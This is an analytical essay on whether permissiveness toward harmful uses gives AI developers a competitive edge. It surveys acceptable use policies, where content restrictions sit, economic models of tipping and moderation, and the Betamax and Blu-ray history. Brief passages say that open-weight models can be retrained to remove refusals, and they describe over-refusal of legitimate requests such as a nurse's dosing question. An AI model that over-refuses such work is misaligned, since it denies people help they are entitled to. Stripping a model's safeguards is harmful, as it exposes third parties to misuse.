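# Could permissiveness toward harmful uses become a competitive advantage among AI developers?

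## What counts as permissiveness, and what counts as an advantage

Developers of general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, set different rules for what their systems will produce and what customers may do with them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers its assistant Claude, prohibits erotic chat, but SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers Grok, a chatbot with a reputation for fewer restrictions, has no general ban on sexual content. A developer is permissive to the extent that it allows outputs or uses that other developers forbid. If permissiveness wins customers, stricter developers lose business. The result could be a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its safeguards because rivals have lowered theirs.

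It is unclear whether permissiveness wins customers. Someone whose request is refused by one assistant can try a rival within a minute, which suggests that it should. But *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a study of 30 developers' terms, points out that most users have no interest in generating forbidden content, so a ban may lose a developer few customers. Nobody has a good count of the people who do want such content. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds ample documentation of AI misuse for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but limited data on how common this misuse is.

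A refusal is a reply in which the system declines a request on grounds of policy or safety. It is an over-refusal if the request was harmless or legitimate. Customers who leave because of over-refusals look the same in sales figures as customers who leave to get help with something harmful. Suppose a nurse asks about lethal doses of a common painkiller to keep a patient safe, gets a refusal and moves to a less restricted assistant. The developer could have kept the nurse by making its system better at telling the nurse's request from a poisoner's, without permitting anything new.

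### Where the restrictions sit

A content restriction is any measure that stops an AI system from giving certain outputs, and developers can put one in five places. The first is the training data. OpenAI reduced the amount of erotic material in GPT-4's training data, according to the company's technical report, which Klyman quotes. The second is refusal training. The same report describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4 further to decline certain instructions, such as direct requests for illicit advice. Developers often do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for replies that human raters prefer.

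A filter is a separate program that checks a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Anthropic tells customers that a real-time block does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. People in cybersecurity and the life sciences can also apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards, so two of its customers can face different limits.

Developers can also act against a user's account. Google looks for misuse with automated systems and human reviewers, and after repeated violations it may restrict a person's whole Google account, according to the help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Developers set further limits in their contract terms, chiefly the acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. Klyman expects such terms to restrain companies, which avoid legal risk, but to change the average individual's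 behaviour very little. Outsiders have had trouble telling how strictly developers enforce these terms. A shorter Stanford CRFM post, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced them.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of these layers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, such as Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026. Material the developer left out of the training data stays out unless someone later trains the model on it. Further training can also remove the model's refusals, and a small firm could obtain the equipment to do this. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), from Hugging Face, which hosts the model for download, puts the practical minimum for a light retraining at one data-centre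 graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. An open-weight model that has been altered or trained to seldom refuse is called an uncensored model. The developer's filters and account enforcement stop working once the model runs on someone else's machine, because the developer no longer sees the requests.

Developers can attach contract terms to the weights they release, but Klyman notes that such licences are hard to enforce because it is unclear whether copyright covers a trained model. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) expressly excludes the company's open-source models. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence without limits on use. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called it "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old", meaning the custom terms on Meta's earlier models. Klyman suggests that a licence like this might sell because a client's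 cautious lawyers may recommend a model without use restrictions over one that has them. Permissiveness would then attract customers who have no forbidden use in mind. For the models it hosts itself, however, Meta requires customers to follow an acceptable use policy and processes their content to detect violations, according to the copy of its August 2026 terms at ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in such documents.

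### Three kinds of permissiveness

Developers can loosen their rules on sexual or offensive content, on help with dangerous or criminal acts, or on military and surveillance uses. The likely buyers differ in each case, so success in one market is weak evidence of success in the others.

Sexual and offensive content appeals mainly to individual consumers, and much of it is lawful. Anthropic's rules forbid requests for an explicit chat between two adult characters, but they clearly allow a parent to ask for help explaining contraception to a teenager. A system that declines the parent's request is over-refusing. People disagree about whether the explicit chat harms anybody, so the number of people who use it doesn't measure the amount of harmful use.

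Criminal uses are more clearly harmful, but the wording of a request is a less reliable guide to them. One person asks for a message that imitates a bank in order to collect passwords. Another pastes in a suspicious e-mail and asks whether it really came from the bank. A crude filter may block both requests, and blocking the second is an over-refusal. Criminals are a difficult market because a developer can hardly advertise to them and risks lawsuits by serving them. The more valuable customers may be security researchers and biologists whose legitimate work involves requests that resemble harmful ones. Meeting their needs can conflict with preventing serious harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

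The few buyers for military and surveillance uses have large budgets and their own lawyers, and they negotiate over the contract as well as the model's behaviour. A police force that wants one protester's movements traced through camera footage is asking for surveillance, but a student who asks how radar follows an aircraft is not, and should get an answer. A strict developer can face serious consequences. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

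### What a developer might gain

An advantage can mean more users, more time per user, more revenue, more profit, or a market share that lasts after rivals respond. These do not always rise together. As an invented example, suppose an assistant has 10 million users, 5% of them pay $20 a month, and the average user costs 60 cents a month to serve. Each month, revenue is $10 million, cost is $6 million and profit is $4 million. The developer then permits erotic role-play, and 2 million people join. They pay at the same 5% rate, which adds $2 million in revenue, but they chat for hours and cost $2 each to serve, which adds $4 million in costs. Users and revenue have both risen by 20% and time spent has risen by more, but profit has halved to $2 million.

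The result depends on what share of the newcomers pay. If 10% pay, the newcomers cover their own cost, and if 20% pay, they bring in $8 million and the developer's profit doubles. So knowing that a permissive product is growing fast, or that its users stay for a long time, isn't enough to tell whether it makes money.

Whether a gain lasts depends on how the market works, and economists have four useful terms for this.

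- A *network effect* is a product's gain in value to each user as more people use it (direct, as with a messaging service) or as more complementary products appear for it (indirect, as with apps for a phone).
- *Tipping* is the point at which network effects carry one product to dominance.
- A *switching cost* is what a user loses in money, time or data by moving to a rival product. With an AI assistant that might be a long chat history, or software that a company has written around one developer's interface.
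- *Multi-homing* is using several competing products at the same time.

In a market that tips toward whichever firm gets ahead, a developer could turn a brief lead in users into a permanent one, even if forbidden content first drew them. High switching costs would also help it keep those users after rivals loosened their own rules. Multi-homing, or using several competing services at once, makes the advantage smaller. Someone who keeps a strict assistant for work and opens a permissive one for the occasional refused request adds one to the permissive developer's user count, but the strict developer loses almost nothing. Direct network effects among chatbots are probably weak, since users gain little from strangers' conversations. Indirect network effects, through the apps that outside programmers build on a model, may be stronger.

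### The written rules in 2024 and now

Klyman collected the acceptable use policies of 30 developers from April 2024 and sorted every explicit prohibition into one of 127 categories. The developers' main prohibitions were similar. All 30 forbade content that breaks the law, 26 named misinformation or disinformation, 26 named harassment or abuse, and 21 named child sexual abuse material or other harm to children. Klyman takes the high rank of misinformation as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. Misinformation may also outrank harm to children partly because a developer that has already banned everything illegal has less need to list child abuse separately.

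The policies differed much more on subjects where a permissive developer might find customers. Only seven explicitly barred weapons-related content, and only seven barred surveillance. Some developers, including DeepSeek, broadly prohibited some types of sexual content, while Meta and Mistral prohibited only content related to prostitution or sexual violence. Nine start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, barred political uses such as campaigning, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Anthropic's policy covered 69 of the 127 categories, OpenAI's covered 46, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates covered just 6. Some models, including Grok-1, an early open-weight version of Grok, had no such policy.

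However, a long list of prohibitions is weak evidence of strictness. Developers of open-weight models prohibited more uses on average than other developers (24.5 versus 20), although they have the least power to act on a violation. Klyman suggests that long lists may burden them less for that reason. The spread within each group was about three times the gap between the groups, so the averages support only tentative conclusions. Some prohibitions also protect the developer's business rather than the public. For example, 22 of the 30 developers barred customers from training other models on their model's outputs or from building a competing service.

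The main developers have rewritten their terms since. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since December of that year. The table uses Mistral AI's rules from November 2025, though ConductAtlas has a newer version dated June 2026. For Meta, the table uses the *Acceptable Use Policy* for the older Llama 3, because Muse Glimmer's licence contains no such rules.

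| Developer | Sexual content | Weapons and crime | Military and surveillance uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans non-consensual intimate content and sexual violence; no general ban on adult content | Bans weapons development, procurement and use, including conventional weapons | Requires approval for national security, police and intelligence work |
| Anthropic | Bans sexually explicit content, including erotic chat | Bans weapons design and development, malware and unauthorised hacking | Bans battlefield management, predictive policing and tracking people without consent; may tailor government contracts |
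| Google | Bans content for pornography or sexual gratification, with possible exceptions for education, science and art | Bans help with illegal activities and violence; no separate clause on weapons | Bans tracking people without consent; no clause on military use |
| SpaceXSI | Bans sexualising children and pornographic likenesses of people; no general ban | Bans weapons of mass destruction, hacking and fraud | Bans espionage and stalking; no clause on military use |
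| Mistral AI | Bans intimate images without consent; no general ban | Bans content related to weapons development | Bans content related to military and warfare |
| Meta (Llama 3) | Bans sexual solicitation and sexual violence; no general ban | Bans weapon development and malware | Bans military, warfare and espionage uses |

A model may refuse a request even if its developer's acceptable use policy does not prohibit it. Klyman distinguishes acceptable use policies, which bind the user, from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model will do and are generally broader. For example, OpenAI's usage policies contain no general ban on adult sexual content, but a subscriber cannot tell from that alone what ChatGPT will write.

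Published policies are even less final for governments. According to Klyman, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. It now grants specific partners exceptions case by case. Anthropic reserves the right to set different limits in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. On its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page, Meta invites government agencies to send a detailed request if their intended use of Llama is currently prohibited.

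## Economic models of when loosening restrictions pays

A developer can estimate the payoff from dropping a content restriction as the revenue from the users it would gain, minus the revenue from the customers who would leave and the expected legal and reputational cost. That expected cost is the size of a possible penalty multiplied by its probability.

In an example with invented figures, a developer expects to gain 5 million users by permitting a use that it now forbids. Each would be worth $20 a year after the cost of serving them, for a total of $100 million. The developer also sells $3 billion of services a year to businesses, and it expects to lose 2% of that, or $60 million, because some clients don't want to be associated with the new content. A 5% chance of a $1 billion penalty adds an expected cost of $50 million, so the developer would lose $10 million overall. A rival with the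 same new users and legal risk but no business contracts would gain $50 million.

The large developer's result is sensitive to the assumed chance of a penalty. It would gain $10 million if that chance were 3% instead of 5%, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within two percentage points. The rival's result is less sensitive, because it would lose money only if the chance exceeded 10%. The rival's owners may also not bear the full penalty. If the company is worth $200 million, a $1 billion fine would bankrupt it, but its owners would lose only the $200 million, so their expected loss from a 5% risk is $10 million rather than $50 million.

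The sum can also mislead if the newcomers want different things. Suppose 3 million of the 5 million only want fewer over-refusals. A developer could earn their $60 million by refusing more accurately, without alienating clients or adding legal risk. The other 2 million, worth $40 million, want the forbidden use itself. Permitting that use would then cost the large developer $70 million and the rival $10 million, so both would do better to fix the over-refusals and keep the ban.

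### Costs that fall on other people

The developer's calculation leaves out any harm it doesn't have to pay for. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a typical market failure, in which the cost of developing a product is lower than its total cost to society. In their example of intimate images made without consent, the person depicted suffers psychological and social harm but is neither the developer nor its customer.

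To continue the invented example, suppose the looser rules led to 20,000 such victims, and a court would value the harm to each at $10,000, for a total of $200 million. The rival would still loosen its rules, because it would earn $100 million and expect to pay only $50 million in penalties. If the victims could recover their full losses, the rival would pay $200 million to earn $100 million, so it would keep the restriction.

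Victims can sue under existing law, but Bengio and colleagues find it unclear how well that law suits general-purpose AI. Harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice, and the developer, the application builder, the deployer and the user may share responsibility. The expected penalty may therefore be low mainly because cases are hard to prove, rather than because the product does little harm.

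### Whether an early lead can last

Loosening a rule could be worth a loss this year if it tipped the market in the developer's favour. Economists developed the theory of markets that tip in the 1980s. *Network Externalities* (Page and Lopatka, 1997) surveys the theory and draws heavily on two papers by Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, from 1985 and 1994.

A direct network effect can grow quickly. Ten fax machines allow 90 pairings of sender and recipient, and an eleventh raises the number to 110. Katz and Shapiro's main example of an indirect effect is computer hardware and the software written for it.

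Expectations can strengthen the effect. Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta (2008) point out in *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* that buyers choose hardware partly by guessing which system will have the most software later. Even if two systems are identical, everyone may end up with the same one because everyone expected it to win.

The economist W. Brian Arthur used a model of competing technologies with increasing returns to show how chance can decide the winner. In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Half naturally prefer one and half prefer the other, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

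In an example with invented numbers, the two products are called Strict and Loose. Each newcomer values their preferred product 4 points above the other, and each existing user adds 0.1 points to a product's value.

1. At first the two products have similar numbers of users, so all newcomers pick their favourite. The lead passes back and forth according to who happens to arrive.
2. After a run of people who prefer Loose, it gets 41 users ahead. That lead is worth 4.1 points, which is more than the 4 points by which other people prefer Strict.
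3. The next person who prefers Strict therefore picks Loose. So does everyone after that, and Strict never gains another user.

If Loose and Strict start level, each has an even chance of locking in the market, which takes about 1,700 arrivals on average. If Loose instead starts with 20 users who came for content that Strict forbids, its chance of taking the whole market rises to about 74%, even if later users have no interest in that content.

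In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) concludes that the winning technology is not necessarily the more efficient one and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily dislodge it. According to Page and Lopatka, however, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that network effects are everywhere but cause market failure only in rare conditions, and they dispute the evidence that better technologies have lost in this way.

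The example depends on two assumptions that fit chatbots badly. One is that extra users always add value. If the benefit stopped growing at 30 users, it could never exceed 3 points, so nobody would give up their preferred product and both would survive. Page and Lopatka note that differences in taste can sustain several standards, as with the IBM PC and the Macintosh.

The other assumption, which Dubé and colleagues also make, is that each person chooses only one product. That is reasonable for an expensive games console, but people can use more than one chatbot. Someone who uses Loose only for requests that Strict refuses has no reason to give it up, however far ahead Strict gets. Loose can't take over the market either, because these users still use Strict for everything else. It keeps its niche as long as the refused requests cover its costs.

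Low switching costs make the niche less secure, since users can leave Loose as easily as they came if Strict drops its ban. Whether Strict does so depends on what it would gain and lose. In the example above, the large developer would lose $10 million by following its rival, and its largest cost would be the $60 million in lost contracts. So a permissive niche may survive because bigger firms would lose too much business elsewhere by competing for it.

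*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) offers some support for lasting niches. Raghavan had language models play Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if it is valid and no other player gives it. Which model did best depended on how much competition there was, and the results suggested that "worse" models would still keep some of the market. Similarly, if all the leading assistants refuse the same request, a weaker one that accepts it has no competition. This is only an analogy, since the experiment did not involve harmful content.

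A niche developer also has to pay for a model. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly because training them costs a great deal and running them costs little. They expect intense competition among models behind the frontier, many of which are open. A permissive firm can avoid most of the training cost by starting from an open-weight model, if its customers will accept a less capable one.

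Chatbots have several features that could keep users or attract new ones. There are no good measurements of these effects, so the following points are inferences from how the products work.

- **User data.** Conversations can help a developer improve its model for everyone, which works like a network effect. However, people who come for erotic role-play mostly supply examples of erotic role-play, and these will do little to improve the model's accounting.
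- **Memory.** One person's saved history does nothing for the next user, so memory can keep customers without tipping the market.
- **Developer tools.** The indirect network effect from applications is weaker when a programmer can connect the same application to several models. The businesses that build applications may also be the customers who most dislike permissiveness.
- **Companion characters.** A user's attachment to one character is a switching cost. If users can publish the characters they create, a bigger library attracts more users, who then create more characters.

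Of these, companion characters give a permissive developer its best chance of tipping a market, because the restricted content may be what users most want to create and share. But winning the market for companion services would not necessarily help the developer sell a general assistant.

### Advertising, subscriptions and moderation

The best level of restriction also depends on who pays. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) studies this question for social media platforms, which moderate content by removing some of their users' posts. Its model places users on a scale from 0 to 1 by how extreme their posts are. More extreme users get more pleasure from posting. All users like reading posts in general, but dislike any more extreme than their own.

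The platform removes every post above some threshold, *y*. A user at position *x*, below the threshold, gets a value of α*x* + *v* − (*y*² − *x*²)/2 from joining. α measures how much more the extreme users enjoy posting, *v* is the value of reading, and the last term is the displeasure from posts more extreme than the user's own position.

Suppose *v* is 0.32 and α is 0.2. With no moderation, only the most extreme 57% of people join, because the others would find the content too unpleasant to read. If the platform removes the most extreme fifth, the other 80% all join. A platform funded by advertising earns money for each user, so it stops there. At that threshold, a subscription platform's least extreme users would get barely enough value to join and would pay nothing. The platform earns more by removing everything above 0.46 and charging the remaining 46% a fee.

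If α is 0.6, extreme users care much more about posting, and the subscription platform now earns most by removing nothing and charging the most extreme 34% about twice as much. The advertising platform still removes the most extreme fifth. In general, Liu and colleagues find that advertising platforms are more likely to moderate, but that subscription platforms are stricter when they do.

Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with the written policies of 103 social media platforms. Only two did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. The advertising platforms tended to have less restrictive policies than the subscription platforms. Two cases are too few to establish much, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

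The model would need a large change to fit chatbots. Its platforms gain users by removing posts that other users dislike reading, but only the person who asks for a private reply sees it. If users weren't bothered by other people's posts, everyone in the model would join an unmoderated service, and moderation could only drive people away. The original argument still applies to public image feeds and shared libraries of characters. For private chats, the more relevant result may be that a subscription firm earns most from a small group with strong tastes.

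Liu and colleagues find that a subscription platform always benefits from more accurate moderation technology, because it can adjust its price to profit from it, but an advertising platform may not, because greater accuracy can shrink its user base. If the same holds for chatbots, developers that depend on subscriptions have a stronger reason to reduce mistaken refusals than those that depend on advertising.

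*Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2025) adds advertisers' preferences to the model. An advertiser gains from reaching more users but loses reputation if the platform carries unsafe content, meaning content that is distasteful to brands but not clearly illegal. When users like such content, the platform has to choose between a bigger audience and happier advertisers.

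In the simplest version, the platform removes nothing if λ ≤ *r*φ, where λ is the advertiser's loss from unsafe content, *r* is the advertiser's revenue from each user it reaches, and φ is how much users like the content. Madio and Quinn's charts use 0.9 for *r* and 0.05 for φ in the case where users like unsafe content, so the threshold is 0.045. The platform would therefore remove nothing at an advertiser loss of 0.04. With the higher of their two moderation costs, it would remove about a tenth of the unsafe content at a loss of 0.3.

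This reasoning applies more easily to chatbots. In the main model, the advertiser's loss does not depend on how many users see the content. That assumption fits a scandal that spreads through the news, and even a private conversation can cause such a scandal if somebody publishes it. The developer of an ad-funded chatbot may therefore have a reason to be strict even when users would prefer otherwise. The developer of a subscription chatbot avoids pressure from advertisers but still faces the legal risk and may have business clients to lose.

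### Whether competition reduces harmful output

Competition may tempt developers to loosen restrictions, but the legal scholar Jiawei Zhang argues in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) that enough competition among chatbots, and between chatbots and other sources of information, can reduce hateful content, bias and misinformation. Zhang therefore considers mandatory content bans and licences unnecessary and warns that they may harm this competition, but accepts that markets can fail and that privacy and copyright need specific rules.

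The argument that competition discourages harmful outputs is convincing when the output hurts the person who chose the chatbot. Someone who gets a false answer about train times can check a website and try another assistant, so a developer that keeps making such errors will lose users. The argument is much weaker for scam messages, because the scammer gets what they wanted and the person who loses money never chose the chatbot. More competition would give the scammer more chatbots to choose from. Competition could either reduce or increase hateful content, because some users want to avoid it and others want help writing it.

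Madio and Quinn reach a less hopeful result for advertising platforms. They model two platforms that compete for users, each of whom joins only one, while advertisers can use both. As it becomes easier for users to switch, the platforms moderate less unless users dislike unsafe content strongly enough. Mild dislike isn't enough because a safer platform attracts more advertisers, and the extra advertisements drive users to its rival. If advertisements didn't annoy users, competition would increase moderation whenever users disliked unsafe content and reduce it whenever they liked it.

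Competition among a developer's business customers works differently. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays for the mistake. Reducing these costs gives an agency an advantage over its rivals, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

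The developer may still spend too little on safety, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. Stronger competition can also reduce the agencies' profits so much that total safety spending falls.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that additional safety training never makes the system less useful. In the model, training reduces the system's errors in finding the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness. The model is therefore a better guide to accuracy than to permissiveness. It can explain why an agency would pay for a chatbot that stops giving bad legal advice, but it can't show whether a developer would give up revenue to refuse a paying scammer.

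Vipra and Korinek raise the possibility that less competition would be safer, because rivalry may push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. A firm with most of the market would suffer most of the losses if a disaster turned the public against AI, whereas a firm with a tenth of the market could leave most of them to its rivals. But a monopolist can also charge more and neglect quality, so Vipra and Korinek want regulators to set standards.

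Zhang's argument is easiest to make for over-refusals. The user whose harmless request is refused is the one harmed by the mistake and can take the request to another developer, so competition should reduce these refusals even where it does nothing to protect third parties.

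## Historical cases from video formats and game consoles

In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a small early lead can make one product dominant. According to the best-known story about home video, pornography gave one format such a lead. Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) launched a rival format, VHS, in 1976. Neither machine could play the other's tapes. In the story, Sony kept pornography off Betamax while JVC allowed it on VHS, so people who wanted explicit films bought VHS recorders and everyone else eventually followed.

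If VHS beat Sony's Betamax because explicit films were available only on VHS, the case would be a very strong precedent for a permissive AI developer, since allowing such content would have won the whole market rather than a niche. This explanation requires that Sony succeeded in keeping explicit films off Betamax. It also requires that many buyers had chosen their recorder to watch such films by 1978, when VHS took the lead.

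### VHS and Betamax

Sony could not have kept pornography off Betamax. Hall (2026), in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars*, points out that Sony sold machines and blank tapes but did not control what other companies recorded on the tapes. Sony did say it would not permit adult films to be made on its equipment, but Hall thinks this probably referred to the company's own duplication service, which copied film studios' master tapes onto cassettes in bulk. A pornographer Sony turned away could go to an independent duplicator.

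Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech* reports that Patchen Barss came to the same conclusion in the book *The Erotic Engine*. Barss found plenty of explicit films on Betamax. In Computerwoche's *Porn industry may be decider in Blu-ray, HD DVD battle*, a member of the adult industry claimed that the industry had pushed video technology more than anyone else, but still recalled that it released films on both formats.

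The timing also fits the story poorly. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) is the source for the production figures below and for the longest recording time each format offered by the end of the year.

| Year | Beta machines made | VHS machines made | Beta's share | Longest Beta recording | Longest VHS recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 424,000 | 339,000 | 56% | 2 hours | 4 hours |
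| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 40% | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 1979 | 851,000 | 1,336,000 | 39% | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |
| 1980 | 1,489,000 | 2,922,000 | 34% | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |

If Beta had kept its 56% share in 1978, its makers would have built about 225,000 more machines and the VHS makers 225,000 fewer. That is about a quarter of the year's VHS output, so pornography could explain the whole change only if it decided the choice of one VHS buyer in four. But Cusumano and colleagues report that three-quarters of American owners in the late 1970s bought no prerecorded tapes. Practically every VHS owner who did buy tapes would have to have picked the machine for explicit films, wrongly believing that Beta had none. The comparison is rough, since the production figures aren't limited to the United States and some owners may have borrowed or rented tapes. Even so, pornography is very unlikely to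 explain the whole change.

Most people used their recorders to tape television programmes and watch them later. Waterman reports in *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films* that American wholesale shipments in 1979 came to 10 million blank cassettes and only 2.6 million prerecorded ones.

Tape length mattered a great deal for that purpose, and the first Betamax tapes lasted one hour. The American television maker RCA had given 200 of its own prototype recorders to customers in 1974 and concluded that nobody would want a machine that recorded for less than two hours, so it turned Betamax down. In February 1977 RCA asked Matsushita, JVC's parent company, for a recorder that could tape a whole football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers and raised the recording time from two hours to four within two months. Sony did not pass four hours until March 1979.

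Sony also handled its potential partners badly. When Hitachi asked to license Betamax in July 1975, Sony refused because it was still improving the design and hoped to win over Matsushita instead. Sony was reluctant to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names, whereas JVC did this readily and let its partners help develop the format. By 1983–84, forty companies sold VHS machines and twelve sold Beta. Toshiba and Sanyo also made Betamax recorders, so Hall exaggerates slightly in describing Sony as almost the only maker.

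The alliances gave VHS more factories and shops. In 1978 Matsushita could make 100,000 recorders a month, while all the Beta manufacturers together could make 65,000. Prices for basic models were generally similar, but in 1977 the American brand Zenith was paying Sony $100 more for each machine than RCA paid Matsushita. RCA cut its prices that August, and Sony and Zenith took more than two months to match the cut. Picture quality did little to help Sony. Hall puts the original Betamax at 250 lines of horizontal resolution and VHS at 240, and Betamax lost that advantage when Sony doubled its recording time.

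Cusumano and colleagues think the alliances and manufacturing capacity are enough to explain VHS's early lead. The Museum of Broadcast Communications instead says that films decided the contest. This is more plausible for the 1980s, when film rental became a large business. VHS already brought in 70% to 90% of American cassette dealers' revenue by 1980, according to one estimate that Cusumano and colleagues cite. The better choice of films on VHS then attracted still more buyers. They think Beta would probably have lost anyway, but that the rental trade kept it from surviving even as a second format.

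By 1983, pornography was a minor part of the prerecorded cassette business. Waterman reports that adult films made up 14% of wholesale volume that year, while cinema films made up 67%.

### Pornography and the spread of video recorders

Pornography was much more important in the first years of home video. American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* summarises the historian Jonathan Coopersmith's research on its role in the adoption of new technologies. Explicit tapes reached American shops in 1977 and made up more than half of all recorded tapes sold over the next few years. Their share fell below 25% by the mid-1980s.

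These figures are consistent with the production figures for Beta and VHS. If half of the 2.6 million prerecorded tapes shipped in 1979 were explicit, that was 1.3 million tapes, or about a tenth of all cassettes shipped that year. Explicit tapes could therefore dominate prerecorded sales even if most recorder owners never bought one.

Barss explains why this minority may still have mattered. Fewer than 1% of American households owned a video recorder in 1979, and people who wanted pornography were willing to pay high prices for machines and tapes. Their money helped keep manufacturers and local shops in business until prices fell and other customers arrived. So pornography may well have helped video recorders spread, but an explicit film sold in both formats gave buyers no reason to choose VHS.

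The date of the first Hollywood tapes affects how much credit pornography should get. American Heritage puts them in 1978, a year after the first explicit tapes, which would mean that early buyers had little else to watch. Other accounts put them in late 1977, when Magnetic Video began selling films licensed from Twentieth Century-Fox. Cusumano and colleagues do not date the first sale, but they describe Magnetic Video as the first company to offer feature films on cassette and say that RCA gave away two Magnetic Video tapes with every recorder in 1978. If the 1977 date is right, pornography had the market to itself for months at most, and even if the 1978 date is right, its head start ended in the year that VHS overtook Beta.

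Coopersmith finds a similar pattern in other technologies. Between a third and a half of the early traffic on Minitel, a French online service that preceded the web, was sexual, and that share fell as more people found other uses for the service. In the 1950s, camera shops quietly rented out pornographic films, which led some customers to buy projectors and screens. In each case the explicit material brought in early customers for a whole class of products, but Coopersmith's evidence doesn't show that it helped one supplier beat another.

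An early association with pornography can also harm a technology's prospects. Digital Trends argues that pay-per-view television became so closely linked with pornography in the 1990s that mainstream film studios looked for other ways to distribute their work, which held back video on demand. This is the writer's judgement, unsupported by sales figures, but a permissive AI developer might face a similar problem when it tries to sell to cautious businesses.

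### How much network effects explain

Economists have used the video recorder market to measure indirect network effects, which worked here through the supply of films.

Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, estimated the strength of this effect and found that it was significant in the contest between the formats. Ohashi concluded from the estimates that Beta would probably have dominated the American market in 1985 if Sony had introduced its recorders aggressively at an early stage. Beta instead disappeared a few years later.

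Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, modeled how consumers chose recorders and how manufacturers set prices, and applied the model to American data from 1981 to 1988. Depending on the year, the VHS network advantage accounted for at least 70.3% to 86.8% of the logarithm of the ratio of VHS to Beta sales. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so each cause can be assigned a share. For example, if VHS outsold Beta by 4 to 1 and the network advantage explained 80% of the logarithm, that advantage alone would have produced a ratio of about 3 to 1. Everything else, such as price and features, would have produced a ratio of about 1.3 to 1, and multiplying the two ratios gives about 4 to 1.

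Park also found that in the early 1980s VHS's advantage came mainly from the number of people buyers expected to own it later, rather than the number who already did.

These results make it more plausible that, if pornography gave VHS even a slight early lead, network effects could have turned it into a large one. But Park's data begin three years after VHS moved ahead, and Ohashi's begin in the year it did, so both studies are better evidence of how the lead grew than of what started it.

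Liebowitz and Margolis, two critics of lock-in theory, argue instead that buyers preferred VHS for its longer recording time, so the market chose the product people wanted. Sony's Betamax lost despite having the early lead, a famous brand and most of the sales until 1977, which suggests that an early lead is not enough to lock in a market.

This argument is compatible with Park's figures, because network effects can also enlarge a lead that a product has earned. Liebowitz and Margolis count an outcome as a serious market failure only if people at the time could have known of a better alternative and had a feasible way to reach it. This is hard to show for Betamax. Their reading suggests that an AI developer whose early users came for forbidden content could still lose them to a rival with a more useful product, as Sony lost its lead to a machine that could record a football game.

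### HD DVD and Blu-ray

People told the Betamax story again when two high-definition successors to the DVD appeared in 2006. Sony led the group behind Blu-ray, and Toshiba led the group behind HD DVD. According to Hall, an executive at the television company E! Entertainment said that year that the pornography industry had killed Betamax and that E! was backing Blu-ray for the same reason. Many others predicted that HD DVD would win because pornographers preferred it, according to Digital Trends. The theory was loose enough to support both predictions.

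The adult film studio Digital Playground switched sides twice in the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD. It chose Blu-ray in 2006, then moved to HD DVD in January 2007, reportedly because the plants that manufactured Blu-ray discs refused to make pornographic ones. By the end of that year it had gone back to Blu-ray. Warner Bros. announced in January 2008 that it would stop releasing films on HD DVD, and Toshiba abandoned the format the following month.

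This was a somewhat better test than the contest between VHS and Betamax, because the refusals by disc plants seem to have limited what a studio could publish. The format with the tighter restriction won, but it had other advantages, including a Blu-ray drive in every PlayStation 3 games console and, eventually, the support of more Hollywood studios. The restriction was also short-lived, since Digital Playground was able to return within the year. And anyone who wanted pornography in 2007 could find it online, so few people had reason to choose a disc player for it. The episode is decent evidence that a company can refuse a small category of content without losing the market. We can't infer from it what would have happened if explicit films had been a large part of disc sales and buyers couldn't have found them elsewhere.

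### Mortal Kombat on two consoles
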